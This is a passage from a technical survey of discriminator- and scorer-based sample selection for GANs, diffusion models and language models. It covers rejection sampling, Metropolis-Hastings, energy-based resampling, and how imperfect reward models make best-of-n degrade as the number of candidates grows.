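Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) later measured precision and recall with this filter on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in *Self-Diagnosing GAN*. They warn that filtering trades diversity for quality and may worsen biases against minority groups, but at the settings they tested, it had little effect on either diversity or quality. For one GAN, precision stayed at 0.68 and recall at 0.44. For another, recall rose from 0.44 to 0.45. FID improved slightly, from 7.12 to 7.04 and from 7.19 to 7.08.

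Their data also show how many candidates a filter would have to reject to restore a rare feature. About 4.2% of the real faces had a moustache, against 0.16% of the faces from an unfiltered GAN. These figures are rough because they come from a classifier that may be wrong up to 5% of the time. If they are right, the average density ratio of moustached faces is about 26. The largest ratio must be at least as high, so exact rejection sampling would accept fewer than 4% of candidates. At an acceptance rate of 50%, no rule can more than double the share of moustaches, to about 0.3%. Lee and colleagues instead changed the training, showing the GAN under-represented photographs more often, and then applied the filter. This raised recall from 0.44 to 0.48 and lowered precision from 0.68 to 0.64, but the share of moustaches reached only 0.23%.

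### The Metropolis-Hastings GAN

Turner, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, wanted a rule that needs neither M nor gamma. They took it from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a target distribution by a random walk. The walk holds one current picture and looks at k candidates in turn. Writing r for the density ratio, it replaces the current picture x with a candidate x′ with probability

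min(1, r(x′)/r(x))

After k candidates, the walk returns its current picture. It always switches to a candidate with a higher ratio than the current picture's but, unlike best-of-n, sometimes switches to one with a lower ratio. For example, if the current picture has a ratio of 2 and the candidate has a ratio of 1, the walk switches half the time. It doesn't need M because it only compares the two ratios with each other.

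With perfect ratios, the walk has the real distribution as its resting point. Suppose the current picture already follows the real distribution. The probability of holding x and then moving to x′ is

p_data(x) × p_gen(x′) × min(1, r(x′)/r(x))

Since p_data(x) equals r(x) × p_gen(x), this becomes p_gen(x) × p_gen(x′) × min(r(x), r(x′)). Swapping x and x′ doesn't change that expression, so moves from x to x′ are as frequent as moves from x′ to x, and the distribution stays the same.

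Such a walk usually needs many steps before a bad starting point stops affecting the result. Turner and colleagues avoid this by starting from a real photograph, which is by definition a sample from the right distribution. If the walk ends without accepting any candidate, they restart from a generated picture so that the method never returns the photograph. They acknowledge that this could introduce a small bias, and they usually set k to 640 to make restarts rare.

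The walk can work quickly when the ratios are moderate, as they are for the dog pictures. Even if it starts from a generated picture, and so uses four candidates in all, the total variation distance between its output and the real distribution is only 0.0125, compared with 0.27 for best-of-4.

#### Calibration

The walk uses the size of the ratios, so the scores must be accurate probabilities. Turner and colleagues tested this on held-out real and generated pictures. They added up the differences between each picture's label (1 for real, 0 for generated) and its score, then divided the total by the standard deviation that correct scores would give. If the scores are correct, the result, Z, should usually lie between −2 and 2. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Z ranged from −78 to 49 over the first 60 passes through the training data.

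To correct the scores, they set aside some data, such as 10% of the training set, and used it to fit a curve from the raw scores to the labels. Z then stayed between −2.9 and 3.6. They tried three kinds of curve and found little difference between them.

Liu, Kothari and Alahi (2019), in *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a discriminator with a good Z isn't necessarily useful. One that scores every picture 0.5 gets a perfect Z on an equal mix of real and generated pictures but can't tell them apart. They prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label, because it also penalises uninformative scores. Across discriminators with different amounts of training, the distance between the selected pictures and the real data had a correlation of 0.77 with the Brier score and 0.07 with Z.

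#### Results

Turner and colleagues report the following Inception Scores for the CIFAR-10 generator.

| Selection rule | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88 | – |
| Discriminator Rejection Sampling | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, k = 640 | 3.11 | 3.38 |

Calibrating the discriminator scores helped both rules. On CelebA, calibration mattered more than the choice of rule: rejection sampling with calibrated scores reached an Inception Score of 2.87, while the walk with raw scores reached only 2.68. But an Inception Score means little for a set of faces, because there are no classes to cover.

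On the same grid of 25 clusters, Turner and colleagues also measured how evenly the samples were spread over the modes, which is a stricter test than counting the modes reached. The walk was on average five times closer to an even spread than Discriminator Rejection Sampling. In a one-dimensional example with a perfect discriminator, the generator almost entirely missed one of four modes, reaching it only with the far tail of another. The walk recovered most of the missing mode. Rejection sampling with gamma missed it completely, as expected, because the gamma shift compresses the largest ratios.

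They also tested the walk with k = 800 on a GAN that produced large, often near-photographic faces. Five people labelled 16 pictures from each method as warped or acceptable. In five cases the unfiltered picture was warped and the selected one was not, and the reverse never happened. The difference is statistically significant, but 16 pictures are too few to judge whether the selected faces were less varied.

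All this takes hundreds of candidates per picture. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came within the first 100, with smaller gains up to about 400. A sharper discriminator makes the walk slower, because fewer candidates look as real as the current picture. The walk accepted over 20% of candidates when the discriminator's AUC was below 0.90, and about 10% when it was 0.95. (AUC is the probability that a random real picture scores higher than a random generated one.)

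### The best rule for a fixed budget

A user who can afford only two or three candidates per picture needs a different guarantee. Verine and colleagues fix the acceptance rate in advance and ask which rule brings the kept samples closest to the real data. Their answer, Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling, accepts each candidate with probability

min(1, c × r(x))

where r(x) is the density ratio and c is a constant that produces the chosen acceptance rate. To find c, they score a set of generated samples and repeatedly halve the range of possible values until the average acceptance probability is right. This also removes the need to estimate M. If the budget allows an acceptance rate of 1/M, then c = 1/M and the rule becomes exact rejection sampling.

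For the dog pictures, an acceptance rate of 0.7 gives c = 0.75. The rule discards all the junk and keeps 75% of the indoor dogs (A) and all the park and beach dogs (B and C). The kept pictures are 43% A, 43% B and 14% C, compared with 40%, 40% and 20% in the real data, so the total variation distance is 0.057. No rule could do better at this rate, because selection can make an output at most 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as common as before, which limits beach dogs to a rise from 10% to 14.3%. Discriminator Rejection Sampling, with gamma adjusted to give the same acceptance rate, produces 47% A, 39% B and 14% C, a distance of 0.070.

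Verine and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal for every f-divergence, a family of distances that includes total variation distance and KL divergence in both directions. Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers and assumes a finite number of possible outputs, but a simple example shows the idea. Suppose a rule accepts only some of the cats and some of the dogs, and cats end up over-represented relative to dogs. Accepting slightly fewer cats and slightly more dogs brings the result closer to the real data at the same acceptance rate. The best rule allows no such improvement, so it accepts each output with probability proportional to its density ratio, except for outputs it already accepts every time.

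The paper also proves that, with K candidates per kept sample, the rule reduces any f-divergence from the real data by at least a fraction (K − 1)/M, up to 100%. For the dogs at an acceptance rate of 0.7, the guaranteed reduction is 21%, while total variation distance actually falls by 71%. On the precision-recall curve, the rule multiplies the precision at any given recall by K, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore helps most when a generator covers the real data but also produces unrealistic samples, and helps little when the samples are realistic but miss modes.

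All these results assume correct density ratios. In practice, the new rule was only slightly better than the older methods. On the 25 clusters, with settings that accepted about 40% of candidates, it produced 92.5% high-quality samples, compared with 89.9% for Discriminator Rejection Sampling, 90.0% for the Metropolis-Hastings walk and 55.8% without selection. All of them reached every mode. The walk took about 14 times as long as either rejection method, and its advantage over Discriminator Rejection Sampling almost disappeared at this budget.

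On CelebA, the new rule had a better FID than Discriminator Rejection Sampling across the budgets tested, and better precision at acceptance rates above 30%. Verine and colleagues also filtered finished CIFAR-10 pictures from a diffusion model. Keeping half of them lowered FID from 1.97 to 1.58. Keeping a quarter, which requires generating twice as many pictures for the same number kept, lowered it only to 1.57. Recall stayed between 86% and 87%.

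#### Training a generator for the filter

If a filter will remove bad samples, a generator can produce more of them in order to cover more of the real data. Verine and colleagues illustrate this with real data that has two peaks and a generator that can only produce a single bell curve. Ordinary training places the curve over one peak, and no filter with a limited sampling budget can then recover the other. Training that takes the filter into account produces a wide curve over both peaks, and the filter removes the samples in between.

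They fine-tuned a GAN on CelebA in this way, with two candidates per kept picture. After filtering, recall rose from 58% to 65% and FID improved from 9.33 to 3.74, while precision fell from 80% to 74%. They also changed the GAN's training loss at the same time, which may explain some of this. When they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a GAN with the standard loss still had the better FID after filtering, 8.43 against 8.98. *Improving the Training of Data-Efficient GANs* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) also moves discriminator rejection sampling into training, for GANs that learn from small datasets.

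### Changing samples instead of discarding them

Every rule in this family works less well when the generator misses modes. Liu and colleagues tested this with eight clusters, two of which held 90% of the real data. They stopped a GAN's training early, when its samples were still poor and didn't cover all the clusters. Discriminator Rejection Sampling and the Metropolis-Hastings walk removed most of the bad samples but did not recover the real distribution. Longer training didn't help, because the GAN then dropped modes altogether. Their own method uses the discriminator to find small changes that make a sample look more realistic, and applies up to 50 of them to each sample. These changes can produce outputs that the original generator never would. With a selection step afterwards, the method recovered all eight clusters with good quality.

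Later work has applied the same idea to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trains a discriminator on real and generated pictures at every noise level. At each step, the method pushes the unfinished picture in the direction that most increases the logarithm of its estimated density ratio. Under idealised assumptions, a perfect discriminator would make the finished pictures follow the real distribution. On ImageNet, the method reached an FID of 1.83 and a recall of 0.64, close to the 1.68 and 0.66 of held-out real photographs. *Diffusion Rejection Sampling* instead accepts or rejects pictures during generation, adding noise back to a rejected picture and returning it to an earlier step. Guidance requires more of the discriminator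 than selection does, because it depends on how the ratio changes as the picture changes. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a discriminator can do well on its usual training loss and still push pictures in the wrong direction, and adds a term to the loss that trains the direction itself.

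## Language models: reranking and resampling whole continuations

Text consists of separate tokens, so a generator can't change a sentence by a tiny amount as it can a picture. Discriminator guidance therefore doesn't carry over directly to text, but selection does. Two early experiments applied a discriminator to the output of a fixed language model and led to different conclusions. In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia, Caccia and colleagues kept the sentences that scored above a threshold, and advised against the method. Deng and colleagues used resampling, and got text that matched real text more closely and that readers preferred.

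### Temperature as a baseline

Lowering a language model's temperature is a low-compute alternative to any filter that gains quality by giving up variety. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At temperature α, the model raises each probability to the power 1/α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At α = 0.5, for example, three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% move to 78%, 20% and 2%. Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature of a model trained on news. At α = 2 the grammar broke down, at 0.7 the sentences were good and varied, and at 0 the model produced the same sentence about a company's share price every time.

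The paper mainly studied language GANs, which other researchers had often judged on quality alone. One common test used artificial data from a known source model and scored generated text by its average negative log-likelihood under that source, where lower is better. LeakGAN, a prominent language GAN, scored 7.04. An ordinary language model scored 9.40 at α = 1, 5.50 at α = 0.4, and 4.58, the best of these scores, at α = 0.001, where it has no variety and repeats a single sequence.

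Caccia and colleagues replaced such tests with a temperature sweep. They generated text at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve instead of a point. A new method is an improvement only if it has better quality than the curve at the same diversity. They measured quality by how probable the generated text was under a language model trained on real text. They measured diversity by training a language model on the generated text and testing how well it predicted real text. A generator that never writes about sport would score badly on diversity, because a model trained on its output would predict sports reports poorly. On sentences from news stories, the ordinary language model beat every GAN they tested along the whole curve.

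### Filtering by discriminator score

In an appendix, they tried a discriminator as an alternative to temperature. They trained it on the language model's samples, left the language model unchanged, and kept only sentences that scored above a threshold. One discriminator had the same architecture as the generator, and another was the best of 100 trained with different settings. Raising the threshold had little effect, though it should have improved quality and reduced diversity. The filtered text covered a much smaller range of quality and diversity than the temperature sweep did, so they recommended against using the method to get high-quality samples.

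This verdict is about how far filtering can move the output. It does not show that filtered text is worse than text sampled at a lower temperature, because a method can move a short distance and still end up slightly above the curve.

Caccia and colleagues did get whole-sentence selection to work with a different score, the sentence's probability under the language model itself. Their method, generator rejection, keeps only sentences whose probability is above a threshold. It did about as well as adjusting the temperature at high diversity and slightly better as diversity fell, probably because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "The" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time, and "The" leads to ten equally likely sentences while "No" leads to only one. At a temperature near 0, the model always starts with "The" and produces sentences that each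 had a probability of 6%. It never produces the "No" sentence, which had a probability of 40% and which a filter on complete sentences would keep. Generator rejection became exponentially slower as the threshold rose, but Caccia and colleagues still recommend it to anyone who wants the best possible samples.

### Resampling with an energy

Deng and colleagues left the language model as it was and multiplied its probabilities by a correction:

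P(x) = P_LM(x) × exp(−E(x)) / Z

P_LM(x) is the language model's probability for a continuation x, and E(x) is its energy, a number that a second network computes from the whole passage. Lower energy makes a continuation more likely. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it sums over every possible continuation, and each of a continuation's 40 tokens can be any of 50,096.

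The second network is a discriminator under another name. Its estimated probability that a passage is real is D = 1/(1 + exp(E)), which rearranges to

exp(−E) = D/(1 − D)

With an ideal discriminator, the right-hand side is the density ratio p_data(x)/P_LM(x). Multiplying P_LM(x) by this ratio gives p_data(x), so Z is 1 and the corrected model is exactly the distribution of real text.

To generate a continuation, the method takes these steps:

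1. Draw 10,000 continuations of the prompt from the language model.
2. Compute the energy of each complete passage.
3. Give each continuation the weight exp(−E) and divide by the sum of all the weights.
4. Pick one continuation at random with these probabilities.

With 10,000 candidates, best-of-n would return only continuations from the very top of the discriminator's ranking, whereas resampling from the same candidates brings the output closer to the real distribution.

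#### Why the batch has to be large

Grover and colleagues derived what resampling produces from a finite batch. An output with weight w becomes more common by a factor of

n × the average of w/(w + the sum of the other n − 1 weights)

If the weights are exact density ratios, they average 1, so the weights of the other n − 1 candidates add up to about n − 1. A continuation that is 50 times as common in real text as in the generator's output becomes nearly 4 times as common with four candidates and about 50 times as common with 10,000. The second figure assumes that a few enormous weights don't dominate the sum.

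A real classifier can produce very uneven weights, because generated samples often contain small artefacts that make them easy to recognise. Grover and colleagues tried two remedies. Flattening raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1, so a power of 0.5 turns weights of 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. Clipping raises any weight below a chosen minimum to that minimum. Both reduce the variance of the results but weaken the correction. In their experiments, simply dividing the weights by their sum worked best.

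Weighting the pictures from two image generators trained on CIFAR-10 improved FID from 58.70 to 55.83 for one and from 20.40 to 17.29 for the other. Real pictures scored 5.20, so the correction removed only part of the difference. On handwritten characters, the classifier ranked some reasonable samples last, perhaps because of details such as a tiny blurred speck. Still, adding weighted generated characters to the training data of a character recogniser raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 68.2%, whereas adding unweighted ones left it unchanged.

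#### What top-k sampling changes

Deng and colleagues drew the candidates for their human evaluation using top-k sampling with k = 10, which allows only the 10 most probable tokens at each step. Without such a limit, language models of that time often produced incoherent text.

The top-k limit breaks the guarantee because resampling starts from the top-k distribution, while the weights correct the full language model's distribution. A continuation with a token outside the top ten can never appear, whatever its weight. If one token in five of real text falls outside the top ten, independently of the others, only about 1 in 7,500 real 40-token continuations can be generated.

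### What the correction achieved

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 17 equally likely tokens. These are the results for news text:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 203 million | 17.57 |
| Larger language model | 408 million | 15.74 |
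| Language model with a left-to-right discriminator | 406 million | 15.57–15.58 |
| Language model with a two-way discriminator | 328 million | 14.61–14.64 |

A left-to-right discriminator uses only earlier tokens to interpret each token, while a two-way discriminator also uses later ones. The two-way version did better than the larger language model, even though it had fewer parameters. The results for the corrected models are ranges because Deng and colleagues had to estimate Z from 100,000 samples. They could calculate the exact result only for the last token, where it agreed well with the estimate.

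The change in perplexity also shows how large a correction resampling must make. The fall from 17.57 to about 14.6 means that the KL divergence, averaged over real text, is about 7.3 nats lower for each 40-token continuation. A typical real continuation is therefore about e^7.3, or roughly 1,500, times as probable under the corrected model as under the original. Picking one of n candidates can make an output at most n times as common, so a batch of 4 or 16 could make only a small part of this correction.

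#### Human preference

Deng and colleagues then showed crowd workers pairs of continuations for 333 news prompts and asked which was more reasonable. Three workers judged each pair. The researchers discarded the votes of workers who failed an attention check, so some pairs ended in a tie. The corrected model won a pair only if more workers preferred its text, so ties counted against it.

With two-way discriminators, the corrected models won on 56% to 60% of prompts, both against the original language model and against larger ones. With the left-to-right discriminator they won on 53% and 50%, and neither result was statistically significant.

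The larger language model beat the smaller one on 46.8% of prompts if ties count as losses and on 54.9% if they count as wins, so about 8% of prompts were ties. If ties were equally common in the other comparisons, a win rate of 56% means the corrected model lost on about 36% of prompts.

Real text beat the best corrected model on only 55% of prompts, but the workers weren't very good at spotting generated text. To qualify, they had to score in the top half on a preliminary test, which meant telling real from generated text more than two-thirds of the time. They also saw only one continuation per model for each prompt, so they couldn't have noticed if a model's continuations had become less varied.

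#### Repetition, log-probability and a second discriminator

The corrected model's text contained a slightly higher share of unique sequences of two, three and four tokens than the original model's, but a lower share than human text. Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues (2020) counted unique sequences within each sample, as they explain in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, a longer account of the work. The result therefore shows that individual passages repeat themselves less. It doesn't measure variety between passages, so a model that gave every prompt the same well-written continuation could score just as well.

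Another test compared the average log-probability of real text with that of a model's own samples. The two averages must be equal if the model matches the real distribution. They differed by 21.64 for the original model and 6.20 for the corrected one, which is encouraging. But each gap uses a different model's log-probabilities, so the figures aren't quite on the same scale, and two different distributions can have the same average.

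Bakhtin and colleagues also tested the samples with a separate discriminator trained on the output of other generators. It classified 17.8% of the original model's samples as human text, compared with 31.8% of the corrected model's. This is better evidence of improvement than the score from the discriminator used for selection, because selecting on that score automatically raises it.

#### A weak language model

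Deng and colleagues warn that the method depends on a language model strong enough to produce plausible continuations. If the model is poor, the discriminator can succeed by detecting crude flaws without learning much about real text. Resampling then mostly removes the worst candidates, and finding a realistic continuation takes an impractically large number of draws.

Bakhtin and colleagues found signs that their discriminators had learned what generated text looks like rather than what real text looks like. Changing five words in a generated passage raised its score to the level of real text, although the changes made the passage less sensible. The discriminators also rated blocks of random tokens as more realistic than real text. These errors matter little when the candidates come from the language model, which almost never produces such passages, but they would matter if someone used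 the same discriminator to select from another source.

### Why the verdicts differed

The difference in selection rules is not enough to explain the results. A threshold tends to reduce variety more than resampling does, and a strict threshold with an informative discriminator should have a large effect. Thresholding eliminated most of the modes in one case on the 25 clusters used to test image methods, but it had very little effect in the experiment by Caccia and colleagues.

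A weak discriminator is a better explanation. If the scores are mostly noise, raising the threshold discards sentences almost at random, which barely changes quality or diversity. Bakhtin and colleagues show how much discriminators of that period varied. On news text, a simple one that only added up a learned score for each token reached an accuracy of 58.6%, small and large recurrent networks reached 77.6% and 80.1%, and a left-to-right transformer reached 88.4%. The language model's own log-likelihood gave an accuracy of 50.8%, close to chance. Deng and colleagues' results also support this explanation, because changing the type of discriminator clearly changed perplexity even with the same language model and selection rule. Readers showed no clear preference for the selections of their left-to-right discriminator, which had almost the same architecture as the language model. One of the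 two discriminators that Caccia and colleagues tried also had almost the same architecture as its language model.

The language model probably contributed as well. Caccia and colleagues describe its sentences at normal temperature as grammatical but often incoherent, which is close to the situation Deng and colleagues warn about. If nearly every candidate has the same kind of flaw, choosing among them with even a good discriminator does little to improve the output.

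The two studies also disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Caccia and colleagues asked whether a filter was a useful alternative to changing the temperature. Deng and colleagues compared their filtered text with unfiltered text at one fixed setting, k = 10, and did not test whether readers would have liked text from a lower temperature or a smaller k just as much. The 56% to 60% preference for their text could therefore come simply from trading variety for quality.

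The lower perplexity is harder to explain that way. Training already adjusts a language model to predict real text as well as it can at a temperature of 1, so lowering the temperature would normally make its perplexity worse. The discriminator must have supplied information that a change in temperature can't. But the perplexity figures are for the corrected model without top-k sampling, and the readers saw text from the version with it. The lower perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee that the version they saw covers real text better.

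Testing both selection rules across a range of temperatures, with the same language model and discriminator, would distinguish between these explanations. On the existing evidence, the quality of the discriminator and the language model probably mattered more than the choice between a threshold and resampling.

### Later work

*Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) applies the same correction to diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in many tokens at once. Because these models predict each token separately, they can produce combinations such as "Los York". At each step, the method draws several complete candidates and resamples them with weights exp(−E). With the same number of steps, this improved generative perplexity by up to 49% over the best competing diffusion model. Generative perplexity measures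 how predictable the output is to another language model, so repetitive text can also score well. In one version, the energy E came from an ordinary language model instead of a discriminator, so the target was that model's distribution and not directly that of real text.

Most later selection methods for language models have a different goal. *Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (2024) analyses systems that generate several answers and return the one a second model ranks highest. It counts a system as successful if the probability of an unacceptable answer falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows. A system that always returned the same acceptable answer would meet this standard perfectly. The standard is reasonable for translation or code, but it does not measure whether a collection of outputs resembles real text.

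There is little direct evidence on discriminators and current models. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) report in *Escaping the Verifier* that Sun and van der Schaar (2025) found that a classifier trained on expert demonstrations works well as the scorer for best-of-n. Researchers who simulate social media users have also used a discriminator to pick the most human-like of 20 replies.

Better language models make the discriminator's task harder. Cai and colleagues trained a critic to tell expert answers from a model's answers while training the model to fool it. As the model approached the experts, the critic could only guess, and training became unstable. It helped to show the critic an expert answer and a model answer side by side and allow it to declare a tie. For selection, a discriminator that can only guess is less of a problem if the user resamples and the discriminator's scores reflect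 its uncertainty, because the weights are then nearly equal and the output stays close to the generator's distribution. Best-of-n still picks the highest-scoring sample, however small the differences between the scores.

A discriminator can also fail when the generator's settings change. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested detectors of generated text on 37 sampling configurations. Changing only the repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing tokens, reduced the AUC of leading detectors from near-perfect "down to null". An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and selecting with such a discriminator would favour the more artificial candidates. Anyone who changes a generator's temperature, k or repetition penalty should therefore retrain the discriminator on samples from the new settings before using it to select.

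## Imperfect scorers: how more candidates select more errors

A discriminator can be right about almost every output and still be a poor selector, because best-of-n returns only the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose a discriminator ranks pictures correctly except for one flawed kind, which makes up 0.1% of the generator's output and always gets the top score. These might be blurred pictures with a photographer's watermark, a mark that the discriminator has learned to associate with real photographs. Best-of-n returns a flawed picture whenever the batch contains one, which has probability

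1 − 0.999^n

This is 2% at n = 20, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000.

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the problem. A test set of 1,000 generated pictures has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones, and one flawed picture lowers the measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

More candidates also remove ordinary failures, but that benefit shrinks quickly. If 20% of the generator's pictures are junk with the lowest score, best-of-4 returns junk 0.16% of the time. It returns the watermarked pictures more often, 0.4% of the time, and a larger n increases that rate.

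### A generator that already matches the data

If the generator's distribution matches the real data's distribution, the ideal discriminator scores every output 0.5. Any differences between a trained discriminator's scores are then errors, and selecting on them can only move the output distribution away from the real one.

Best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the scores, so it moves the output by a total variation distance of about 0.47 even if the scores are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. With the same scores, resampling from a large batch moves the output by only about 0.01.

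Selecting for the discriminator's errors doesn't improve the pictures, and how much it changes them depends on what the errors are related to. If the discriminator slightly prefers bright pictures, the kept pictures will be noticeably brighter. If its scores depend on details that nobody would notice or care about, the mix of subjects and styles may hardly change.

Most generators don't match the data this well. But as a generator improves, less of the variation in scores reflects real differences in density ratio, so the scorer's errors have more influence on which candidate is selected.

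### Why results can rise and then fall

Much of the evidence on imperfect scorers comes from language models and reward models. Reward models score quality or correctness rather than realism, but best-of-n uses their scores the same way it uses a discriminator's.

Random error alone doesn't make the results worse as n grows. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. For any n, best-of-n then achieves on average 71% of the improvement it would with a perfect scorer, so average quality keeps rising with n.

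Quality falls only if bad outputs are especially common among the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this for questions with right and wrong answers, where best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of the two groups matter most when there are few candidates, but with many, the selected answer comes from the group whose scores are more spread out, even if its average is lower.

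If both groups' scores follow bell curves, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For example, suppose half the answers are right. Right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula puts the turning point, n*, at 7.4. Accuracy rises from 50% with one candidate to 64% with eight, then falls to 45% with 100 and 21% with 1,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead, n* would be about 3,000, and a user drawing a typical number of candidates might never see a decline. The turning point is very sensitive to the spread of the scores, which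 users rarely know.

Yano and colleagues suggest estimating it without knowing which answers are right, by fitting two bell curves to the scores and assuming the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that assumption holds.

### Accuracy on maths problems

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated between 1 and 512 answers per problem, and a reward model called OASST chose one. The share of chosen answers that were correct peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Two other reward models produced the same pattern.

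Their remedy, a form of pessimism, is to lower a score when there is reason to doubt it. They trained a small second network on the language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems, to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts these features well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each candidate's score and keeps the candidate with the highest result.

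The researchers also tried the penalty without the reward model and tested all three selectors on two harder problem sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selector | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
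| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points and prevented most of the decline. The paper's headline figure of 15.5% is the relative gain of the combined method at its best n over the reward model at n = 512.

Choosing the most typical answer without the reward model outperformed using the reward model alone on all three sets. It also outperformed the combination on the two harder sets. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual answers.

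In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so some of the penalty's success may come from favouring answers in the expected format.

The penalty has to recognise unusual answers well, and more accurate feature prediction doesn't guarantee this. Larger prediction networks had about half the error of the small ones but led to slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's worked much worse.

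### Ranking candidates for the same prompt

A scorer can also look better than it is because its test compares outputs across different prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores. Yet choosing the top-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. This method picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

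Most of the agreement was about which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help choose between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly largely solved the problem of ties. In a test with pairs of responses, this raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised the results. The gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four responses.

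Realism discriminators could have a similar problem. Suppose every generated picture has the same faint grid pattern. A discriminator can use the pattern to separate real from generated pictures almost perfectly, but the pattern doesn't help it identify the most realistic generated picture. High accuracy at telling real from generated pictures is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator can choose well between candidates.

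### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). This reduces the influence of the top score, especially when the temperature λ is high. As n grows, the output approaches a fixed distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to its probability under the generator times exp(score/λ).

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from this target falls in proportion to 1/n. A low temperature λ requires many more candidates. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound at n = 16 is 0.017 nats if λ = 1, but 344 nats if λ = 0.1, which is too large to be useful.

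Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound how far the method can drift from the generator. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−R/λ))]

This bound never exceeds R/λ, however many candidates there are. With R = 1 and λ = 0.5, it is 1.66 nats at n = 16 and 1.99 at n = 1,000. The corresponding bound for plain best-of-n grows from 1.84 to 5.91 nats over the same range and keeps growing with n.

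They also bound the regret, which is the average true reward of the best possible outputs minus that of the selected ones. The bound has three parts, which come from the scorer's errors, the limited number of candidates, and the random choice itself, which sometimes misses the best candidate. Lowering the temperature reduces the third part but gives more weight to the scorer's largest errors.

In the rare-flaw example, suppose the scorer gives a score of 1 to the 0.1% of outputs that deserve 0, and scores everything else correctly. At a very high temperature, the error that enters the bound is the mean squared error, 0.001. It rises to 0.03 at λ = 0.2 and 0.31 at λ = 0.1. For plain best-of-n it is 1, the same as if the scorer were completely wrong about every output.

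With a perfect scorer, plain best-of-n has the smaller regret bound, because the random choice in soft best-of-n only adds regret. With a flawed scorer, soft best-of-n can have the smaller bound if the temperature is well chosen. A smaller bound doesn't prove smaller regret, but Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a language model judged the responses selected for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With a weak reward model, the results got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

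### Is plain best-of-n good enough?

Two papers give different but compatible answers to whether plain best-of-n makes the best possible use of an imperfect scorer, because they measure success differently and make different assumptions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, conclude that it generally doesn't. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which Adam Block also co-wrote, concludes that it does if the user chooses n well.

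| | Huang and colleagues | *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the generator's ordinary outputs |
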